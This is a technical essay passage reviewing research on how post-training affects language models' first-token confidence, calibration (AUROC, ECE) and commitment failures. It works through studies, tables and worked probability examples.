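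The formula has two limits as an explanation of early-token confidence. It describes prompts on which the model received rewards, so on a new question the first token will carry this information only if what the model learned generalises. The formula also compares openings within a single question. If every opening to an easy problem succeeds 90 per cent of the time and every opening to a hard one 10 per cent of the time, the optimum leaves both first-token distributions unchanged. A model could then be much more likely to solve the easy problem without being any more confident in its first token.

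### Sharpening whole answers or single tokens

A model's probabilities can also become more concentrated without any information about which answers are right. Lowering the temperature does this one token at a time. Another method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the power distribution. (This α is unrelated to the fraction in the update experiment.) *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that the two methods give different first-token probabilities.

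In the example, every answer has two tokens, each either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, the next token is equally likely to be a or b. The table compares a temperature of 1/2, which squares each token's probability, with a power of 2, which squares each whole answer's probability.

| Distribution | aa | ab | ba | bb | Total beginning with b |
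|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Power 2 | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At the first token, lowering the temperature squares only the token's own probability. The weights are 0.6² = 0.36 for a and 0.4² = 0.16 for b, so b's probability is 0.308. The power distribution also multiplies each weight by the sum of the squared probabilities of the continuations, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. The weights become 0.295 and 0.080, and b's probability falls to 0.213. The first token's probability under the power distribution therefore contains information about how certain the rest of the answer is, which lowering the temperature can't add.

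Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared the two kinds of sampling on 250 competition mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a power of 4. A single answer sampled at the corresponding temperature, 1/4, was right 66.8 per cent of the time. Approximate sampling from the power distribution, with sixteen candidate answers per problem, was right 79.2 per cent of the time. This method used no reference answers, so all of the gain came from probabilities the model already had.

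A model can be certain about the rest of an answer even when the answer is wrong. Suppose ba and bb were two spellings of the right answer and both answers beginning with a were wrong. The power distribution would cut the probability of b from 0.40 to 0.213, because neither spelling is very probable alone. A reward for correctness would instead raise it to 0.64 at β = 1.

The two cases fit the same formula with different rewards. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Tomihari and Sato that the power distribution is optimal when the reward is the logarithm of the model's own probability for the answer. With that reward, the formula for π* gives a power of 1 + 1/β, so β = 1 corresponds to the power of 2 in the table. Training a model on its own confidence therefore strengthens its existing preferences, while training it on correctness can reverse them.

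Some post-trained models seem to gain little from further sharpening the probability distribution over each next token. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/4 improved accuracy on competition mathematics by 19.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.0 for Qwen3-8B-Base. It improved accuracy by only 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and not at all for deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained with rewards for correct answers. These models differ in more than their post-training, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that sampling settings had little effect on Llama 3 70B after post-training.

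### Why training can overshoot the optimum

In the reward formula, an opener such as "Let" should gain probability only if solutions that begin with it succeed more often. Common training methods do not measure the opener's contribution separately. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers widely use to train models on mathematics, samples a group of responses to the same problem and checks their final answers. It then gives each response an advantage:

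advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

As Kim and No point out, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. If the advantage is positive, the update makes all of those tokens more likely, including opening words that contributed nothing to the solution.

Suppose six of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Seven of the responses begin with "Let". The other begins with "First" and is wrong because of an arithmetic slip hundreds of tokens later. "First" receives −1.73 and the seven uses of "Let" receive a total of +1.73. The update moves probability from "First" to "Let", although neither word affected the result.

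Kim and No argue that the most common opener benefits because it has more chances to appear in successful responses. This can't be the whole explanation, because a common opener also appears in more failures. If all eight responses began with "Let", the positive and negative advantages would cancel exactly. In the example with one "First", if the openers were equally good, the response beginning with "First" would be right three times out of four, and "First" would receive +0.58 each time it was right. Its average credit over many such groups would be zero.

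Equal credit can still lead to lasting concentration in at least two ways. First, the errors cancel only on average, so an opener can lose probability by chance in a few early groups. It then comes up less often and has fewer chances to recover. Second, small real differences between openers can build up over many updates. The 2:1 limit in the earlier example applies to the optimum with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model that always answers correctly earns the same reward whether it uses one opener or both, so nothing in the objective preserves the second opener.

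Kim and No observed this kind of sharpening. The probability of the top first token rose steadily during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. Before training, forcing the model to start with its twentieth most likely opener instead of its most likely one had lowered accuracy only from 87.7 to 85.4 per cent. With those success rates, the reward formula would raise the probability of the most likely opener by at most about 3 per cent relative to that of the twentieth, however small β was. An opener could matter more on individual problems than on average, but a steady rise is hard to explain by differences this small.

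Directly updating the first token does not seem to be what makes the training work. When Kim and No removed that token from the training loss for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its accuracy was 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent under ordinary GRPO. This result doesn't show how much of the sharpening came from the direct update, because training on later tokens changes shared parameters and can affect the first token too.

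Kim and No also tried making the first tokens more varied during training. For each problem, they picked four first tokens at random from the model's twenty most likely and sampled the same number of responses from each. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top first token's probability stayed fairly stable, and accuracy reached 91.9 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent under ordinary GRPO. The model could therefore become at least as accurate without concentrating more probability on its top first token.

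## Does post-training make the first token a better guide to correctness?

Post-training can concentrate probability on fewer tokens without changing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it acted only like a lower temperature, confidence would rise on every question, but the ranking of answers and the AUROC would stay about the same. The first token becomes a better guide only if post-training raises its probability more when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

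Yeom and colleagues make the most direct case that this happens. Their paper is mainly about commitment failures, in which a model gives a wrong answer despite putting substantial probability on the right one. They compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions at the first position of the response, focusing on four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly in the instruction-tuned models, with AUROCs of 0.974 to 0.999, compared with 0.558 to 0.748 in the base models. Linear probes on the hidden states, the internal activations that the output layer turns into next-token probabilities, also scored higher in the instruction-tuned models, by 0.08 on average. The last layer of the instruction-tuned models also directed more of its attention to the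 question, by 9 percentage points on average. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens, and Yeom and colleagues consider the increase consistent with the model already retrieving the answer.

They conclude that post-training moves information about correctness to the start of the response. But much of their evidence has a simpler explanation. The instruction-tuned models start with the answer, and these base models usually don't.

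### A score that needs the right answer

Nobody could use the near-perfect score to detect errors, because computing it requires knowing which option is correct. The AUROC is also almost certain to be high once a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, even if this sharpening adds no information about correctness. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01 on every question. The correct option then has 0.97 when the model is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, so the AUROC is 1. But the top probability, which a user can see, is 0.97 every time, so its AUROC is 0.5.

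Filler can also make a base model look worse on this measure than it is. The share of probability that goes to filler instead of option letters varies between questions, so without rescaling, a wrong answer to one question can get a higher probability than a right answer to another.

### The score a user could compute

In an appendix, Yeom and colleagues report AUROCs for the probability of the generated token. A user could compute this probability without knowing the correct answer. They tested each model on 3,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries.

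| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | AUROC, base | AUROC, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 14.8% | 0.755 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.8% | 31.4% | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 0.812 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5% | 44.7% | 0.745 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.3% | 36.4% | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1.8% | 8.3% | 0.524 | 0.759 |
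| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.0% | 11.0% | 0.307 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.0% | 24.6% | 0.296 | 0.832 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.0% | 29.4% | 0.318 | 0.806 |

In all five Llama and Qwen2.5 pairs, the base model's probability was a better guide to correctness than the post-trained model's, by 0.04 on average. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of each difference is roughly 0.013 to 0.02. The gaps for Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 72B are therefore well beyond chance, the one for Llama 70B is borderline, and those for the two smallest Llama models could easily be noise.

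Instruction tuning does better only in the Qwen3.5 pairs, but by such large margins (0.24 to 0.54) that it is also ahead by 0.17 on average across all nine pairs. The Qwen3.5 base models got only 1 to 3 per cent of the questions right, and their most probable first token was a line break, with a probability of 0.93 to 0.99 in the 2B and 4B models.

Three of the four also had AUROCs near 0.3, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. One plausible reason is that responses opening with a line break score as very confident but rarely contain the answer. The few responses that begin with an answer would then have less concentrated first-token distributions but be more likely to be correct.

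The appendix also indicates which models started with the answer. The Llama 8B base model gave about 950 correct answers, and in 885 of them the concept mass of the correct answer was at least 0.2 at the first position. After instruction tuning, this was true of 941 out of about 980 correct answers. For Qwen3.5 9B, it was true of only 12 out of about 90 in the base model and 840 out of about 880 after instruction tuning. The Llama pair therefore compares two models that usually start with the answer, while in the Qwen3.5 pair only the instruction-tuned model usually does.

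The appendix lists "answer / The" as the most probable first token for the two smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models and only "answer" for the two larger ones. Given the counts above, "answer" is probably a placeholder for the first token of whatever the answer was. If the models had literally begun with the word "answer", the correct names could hardly have had so much probability at that position. The meaning of "The" is less clear, because it could begin either a title or a full sentence. In a full sentence the answer would come later, so the smallest models may not always commit to an answer at the first position.

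It is also unclear whether the AUROCs in the table describe the first token alone. The table gives 0.806 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 9B, the same figure that Yeom and colleagues give elsewhere for the average log-probability of the whole answer. The first token alone scored 0.812. The difference is tiny for this model, whose answers are short, but it could be larger for a base model that keeps writing after its answer.

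Instruction tuning does not clearly make concept mass a better guide to correctness either, even though concept mass uses the list of correct answers. Its AUROC rose for Llama 1B and 3B, but fell for Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

### Position, hidden state and output layer

Post-training could make the first token more informative by moving the answer to the first position, adding information about correctness to the hidden state, or making the output layer express more of the information already there. Yeom and colleagues argue that more than formatting is involved, because the probes read the hidden state before the model has written anything.

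The probe results are weaker than the main text suggests. In the appendix, the instruction-tuned models' average advantage with last-layer probes is only about 0.025, compared with 0.08 in the main text, and the base model is slightly ahead at 9 billion parameters. After each model had written one token, the average difference was about zero. This would be expected if the base models mostly wrote a line break before answering.

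The gap was larger in the middle layers, at about 0.12, which is better evidence that the hidden states differ. But a model that is about to write a line break may not have started to retrieve the answer, so position could explain even this gap, as well as the difference in attention. Repeating both measurements at the base model's own commitment step would help distinguish the explanations.

Yeom and colleagues infer that the output layer amplifies what the hidden state contains, because the gap in the output score, 0.29 on average, is much larger than the gap between the probes. But the two gaps aren't comparable, because only the output score uses the correct option. The output layer also computes its probabilities from the last hidden state alone, so it can make information easier to read but can't add any.

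Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) provide a fairer comparison in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by scoring each model where its answer appears. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, let the models answer in free text, and then located the answer inside each response, for example "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. One of their scores is the lowest token probability, computed over either the whole response or only the answer tokens. They also trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last answer token. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were as follows.

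| Model | Lowest probability, whole response | Lowest probability, answer tokens | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

When the whole response is scored, the instruction-tuned models look much worse than their base versions, by 0.23 for Mistral and 0.12 for Llama. Scoring only the answer tokens reduces the gaps to 0.11 and 0.03. Formatting seems to have disadvantaged the instruction-tuned models here, probably because uncertain wording around the answer obscured the signal, whereas in the Qwen3.5 comparison it disadvantaged the base models. A comparison that ignores where the answer is can therefore favour either kind of model, depending on the prompt.

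Across all ten datasets, post-training had no consistent effect on the answer-token score. The average change was −0.02 for Mistral and close to zero for Llama. But on the three datasets that test factual recall without supplying documents (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles), the base model scored higher in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other.

The probes give some evidence that post-training adds information to the hidden state. At the answer, they had a higher AUROC on the instruction-tuned model than on the base model in 15 of 20 comparisons, though the average lead was only 0.03. On TriviaQA, the base models' probabilities ranked answers about as well as the probes did, but the instruction-tuned models' probabilities ranked them less well than their probes did, by 0.11 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. So on factual questions like these, post-training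 may have reduced, rather than amplified, how much of the hidden state's information the output probabilities reflect.

These comparisons are limited because Orgad and colleagues prompted the base and instruction-tuned models differently. The score also covers every token of the answer, so a low value may come from a token after the first. The probes were trained on thousands of marked answers, so they take more work to set up than a probability score.

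### Other matched pairs

The most favourable result for post-training comes from an older study of Llama 2. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compared the base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. After post-training, the total log-probability of the response was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones on all five datasets. Its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.67 on average, and from 0.61 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

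But total log-probability falls with every token a model writes. A base model that answers correctly and then keeps writing gets a low score because of the extra text, so this improvement may also be partly due to formatting. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC rose on three datasets and fell on two, including a drop from 0.89 to 0.78 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Tomani and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable.

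Results on code are mixed too. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran two model pairs on 378 short programming tasks and used the average token probability of the whole program as the score. In OpenCoder, instruction tuning raised the average confidence of failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, but the confidence of passing programs rose by a similar amount. The AUROC fell from 0.523 to 0.509, which could easily be chance (the 95 per cent interval for the change is −0.09 to 0.07).

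In DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565, with an interval for the change of 0.04 to 0.21. The improvement is probably real, but it moved the score from slightly misleading to slightly informative. A model's average confidence over a program is also very different from its confidence in the first token of a factual answer, so these results mainly show that a model can become more confident in its failures whether or not its confidence becomes a better guide to correctness.

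*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) estimates a model's uncertainty from how similar its sampled answers are in meaning. This method clearly outperformed existing ones on instruction-tuned models but only marginally on others, and the paper suggests that token probabilities work better without instruction tuning. But the comparison was between groups of models, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

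How researchers prompt a base model may matter as much as which model they test. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model completing text scored 0.116 higher on factual recall than its instruction-tuned version did through a chat interface, and it led on every type of fact tested. The study did not directly measure confidence, but its results make it hard to believe that the 1 to 3 per cent accuracy of the Qwen3.5 base models reflects what they know.

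### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need the base and post-trained versions of a model to start with the answer under the same prompt. A few worked examples with one-word or one-name answers, each following "Answer:", should achieve this, and researchers could check that the first token carries content. They could then add the post-training update to the base model in steps, as Jang and colleagues did, and compute the AUROC of the first token's probability at each step. If formatting explains the apparent benefit of post-training, the AUROC should stay flat or fall as the update grows.

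Accuracy would also change during post-training, which can shift the AUROC even if confidence stays equally informative. One remedy is to repeat the analysis on only the questions that every version of the model answers the same way, so that correctness is fixed and only the confidence scores can differ. This would exclude the questions where tuning changes the answer, so the researchers would need to report both analyses.

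The same design could separate changes in the hidden state from changes in the output layer. Probing the hidden state at each step would show whether its information about correctness increases. Applying only the output layer's update to the base model would show whether that layer makes the existing information easier to read.

Some model series, such as OLMo 2, include a released version from the end of each training stage, so researchers could run the same test separately for instruction tuning, preference training and training with rewards for correct answers. Training with rewards for correct answers has the clearest reason to help, because it makes first tokens that lead to right answers more likely.

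## Do the probabilities still match accuracy after post-training?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that base models of up to 52 billion parameters gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options, but looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning on human preferences. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for the same pattern. Its own experiments, on newer models, separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format.

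### Six model pairs on multiple-choice questions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave MMLU questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D after "Answer:". They ran each instruction-tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's.

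| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
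| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. Both steps made calibration worse in all six pairs. The chat format can't have caused the larger increase in ECE, because the prompt was the same before and after instruction tuning.

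An overconfident model's ECE is highest when the model gives every answer a probability of 1, and it then equals the model's error rate. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong 41.9 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.421, so it was about as overconfident as it could be. The larger Gemma was also close to its maximum. Each Llama model's ECE was a little over half its error rate, so the 70B model's lower ECE mostly reflects fewer mistakes rather than lower probabilities.

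This comparison assumes that the ECE covers only the answer each model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as covering all four options, but their Brier scores don't fit that description. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Gemma 3 4B, with 58 per cent accuracy, had a Brier score of 0.416. It could not have scored above about 0.36 if the average covered all four options, because their probabilities sum to at most 1. It would have scored about 0.42 if the average covered only its chosen answers and it was almost certain every time.

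The sample also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With that many questions, chance can move a model's accuracy by two or three percentage points, and its ECE by a similar amount. The rise in ECE from instruction tuning is mostly much larger than this, but the extra rise from the chat template is not. The main evidence for that extra rise is that it appeared in all six models.

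### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the paper's title from a different experiment, in which they showed a model a question and an answer, then asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a written percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

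Moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn raised the six models' average confidence by 0.158 on the first measure, 0.181 on the second and 0.268 on the third. ECE rose by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 on the same measures. A model's confidence in a question's four options should total 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 198 to 315 per cent for answers in the assistant's turn and 135 to 243 per cent for answers in the user's message. OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence rising by 0.076 to 0.222.

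Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have given only if it was confident. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's. A chat template provides one by labeling each turn. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would produce the opposite result.

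But the model would not have chosen most of its "own" answers on MMLU. The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. On such a set, anything that lowers confidence in every answer will reduce ECE, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording also differed, at least in the percentage version, which asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. However, the bias also appeared on tasks without fixed options, including school mathematics and an open-ended version of MMLU, where the average rise in ECE was between 0.063 and 0.181.

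The bias affects what a model reports after it has seen an answer, so it can't explain why the probability of the first letter was already too high. The chat template also doesn't always worsen calibration when a model judges an answer. On the "true" measure, adding the template to the six instruction-tuned models lowered ECE in three and raised it in the other three.

### Model pairs in which calibration improved

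Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on calibration in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026). The models sorted requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories with short names such as "alarm query". In five of eight model pairs, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after instruction tuning, and in the other three it was lower.

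| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 |

The average hardly changed, from 0.209 to 0.211. Ganesh and colleagues used 500 requests, so the small rise for Llama 3.2 1B could be due to chance, but the large falls for the two Qwen models are unlikely to be. Sample size is therefore not a good reason to prefer the MMLU result.

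The way the two studies measured confidence may matter more. The MMLU study used the probability of one letter. Ganesh and colleagues let the model write the category name freely and used the probability of its whole answer, which tends to be lower for long names and for names the model could write in several ways.

This score can be too low, as it was for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's error rate was 31.2 per cent, so overconfidence alone could not have produced an ECE above 0.312. Its ECE was 0.396, so many of its answers must have had probabilities below their accuracy. Post-training concentrates probability, which can bring an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. The same change makes calibration worse on MMLU, where base models start out nearly calibrated. This would explain why the results differ, but Ganesh and colleagues don't report whether each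 model was overconfident or underconfident, so it remains a guess for the two Qwen models.

The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on the training data and method. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the early open-weight model LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions. One of their tests scored only the first token of each name in Wikipedia passages, which is close to measuring first-token confidence in a short answer. Alpaca, a rather uniform set of instructions and responses written by a GPT model, damaged calibration more than OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers. Longer training on either set nearly always made calibration worse. LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, did much less damage.

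Zhu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to calibration. They used LoRA for this stage as well, so the result may have more to do with LoRA than with reinforcement learning.

### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Good calibration in base models is surprising, because pretraining doesn't explicitly train them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample 50 responses to a question and group them by meaning, as in semantic agreement. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group has the correct answer. When each possible answer has its own first token, semantic confidence is the same as the probability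 of the top first token, so their explanation also covers early-token confidence in that case.

The argument starts from what miscalibration would cost. Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. The part of its pretraining penalty that depends on this confidence is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

At a confidence of 0.6, the penalty would be 0.673. The model could reach that confidence by multiplying the probability of every response in the largest group by 0.643 and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when raising or lowering the probability of its top answer, according to its confidence in that answer, can't reduce its average penalty.

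Because pretraining lowers the penalty over an enormous amount of text, the argument assumes that it has found any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for real language models. The assumption also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that it may fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, presumably because people often write the wrong answer. However, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that set when large models could see the answer options.

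The remaining question is whether a model can easily learn this adjustment, which it has to make one token at a time, starting with the first. Suppose a model answering the question about *The Origin of Species* starts with "Charles" with probability 0.4, "The" with probability 0.5 and "Alfred" with probability 0.1. "Charles" always leads to Darwin, "The" leads to a sentence naming Darwin 60 per cent of the time, and "Alfred" never leads to Darwin. The total probability of Darwin is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. To lower it to 0.6 with this adjustment, the model would have to change the three first-token probabilities to about 0.343, 0.524 and 0.133.

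"The" becomes slightly more likely, even though it leads to "Darwin" more often than not. To make this change correctly, the model needs to represent both its overall chance of answering "Darwin" and its chance of doing so after each possible opening. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that once the model has these numbers, it needs only a small extra computation. Their theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can estimate, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct.

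Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, can break this condition. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, so it can't tell which opening words would make an overconfident answer less likely. Reinforcement learning breaks an earlier step of the argument, because it replaces the training objective that penalized miscalibration.

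### Why a reward for being right favours overconfidence

Suppose a model faces many questions that all look alike to it. Answer A is right for 70 per cent of them and answer B for the other 30 per cent, and the model can't tell which are which. If it gives A with probability q, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This keeps rising until q reaches 1. The pretraining penalty, in contrast, is lowest at the honest figure of 0.7.

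| Probability of A | Average reward | Average pretraining penalty | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.639 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.765 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 1.389 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.30 |

A model that keeps A's probability at 0.7 gives B in 30 per cent of its responses, and B is usually wrong. Always giving A raises the accuracy of its sampled responses from 58 to 70 per cent. The reward depends only on the answer, so a wrong answer receives the same reward whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. The pretraining penalty, by contrast, discourages near-certainty in A, because in the 30 per cent of cases where B is right, the penalty keeps growing as B's probability approaches zero.

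A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this but doesn't stop it. In the earlier formula for the best possible distribution, the average rewards for A and B are now 0.7 and 0.3, so training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4/β). The probability of A rises from a calibrated 0.7 to 0.84 when β is 0.5, and to 0.99 when β is 0.1.

The probabilities can still rank questions by reliability after this change. In a second group of questions, A is right 95 per cent of the time and the model starts at 0.95. With β at 0.5, its probability rises to 0.99, compared with 0.84 for the first group. The model is now overconfident on both groups but still gives the more reliable answers a higher probability. This fits the finding of Plaut and colleagues that chat models' probabilities were often too high but still helped predict which answers were right. As β approaches zero, however, both probabilities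 approach 1 and the difference between them becomes too small to be much use.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems. Every prompt included five worked examples in the required answer style: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) a chain of thought. Because the examples showed base models how to answer, these comparisons largely avoid the formatting problem that affected the Qwen3.5 base models.

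Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To find out which stage of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two models derived from it, one trained on instructions and one trained further with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. The theory predicts this, because instruction tuning keeps the pretraining penalty and DPO does not. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't directly test a reward for correct answers, because DPO learns from preferences rather than from a check of the final answer.

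The result also seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning harmed calibration. Both findings could hold if keeping the pretraining penalty helps only when the penalty also applies to new text. Zhu and colleagues trained for three passes over a small set of instructions, and a model can keep improving on examples it has already seen while getting worse on others. That would explain why longer training made calibration worse, and why more varied data and LoRA limited the harm.

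Base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but chain-of-thought reasoning made them underconfident on the same kinds of problem. For example, if 60 per cent of a model's samples reach the right answer on each problem and the rest are scattered over different wrong answers, the most common answer is always right. Accuracy is then 100 per cent, but confidence is only 60 per cent. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on harder competition-style problems.

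Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to state their own final answers without reasoning first, and measured how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the real one. Models that predicted their own answers well also tended to be well calibrated. Most of the poor predictions came from chain-of-thought responses, so the trend could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. But the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, both predicted its answers poorly and was poorly calibrated when it had to write full sentences without reasoning, which makes the result more convincing.

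## How can a model commit confidently to a wrong answer while giving weight to the right one?

A model can give the right answer a large share of its probability and still write a wrong one, because greedy decoding compares single tokens rather than whole answers. Concept mass measures that share. Yeom and colleagues define it as

concept mass = Σ P(v | question, tokens so far), summed over all tokens v in S,

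where S contains the first token of every accepted form of the right answer. They take the accepted forms from the dataset, usually 5 to 20 per question, and vary the capital letters and the leading space. S then typically has 12 to 20 tokens.

In the St Basil's Cathedral example, the model gives the beginnings of accepted answers a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". But the most probable single token is "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. Greedy decoding therefore picks "Mos", although sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce an accepted beginning about half the time.

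The figure of 0.501 may be too high, because concept mass counts the first tokens of answers rather than whole answers. "Saint" also begins the names of other cathedrals, and "C" begins many names. This problem affects most of the cases that Yeom and colleagues count.

### How often the right answer had weight

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2 when the model began its answer. On the same 3,000 short factual questions, commitment failures made up 16 to 47 per cent of errors, depending on which of the nine instruction-tuned models was tested. In a minority of these failures, the first token was already wrong, as with "Mos". In the rest, the model began with an accepted token but continued into a wrong answer.

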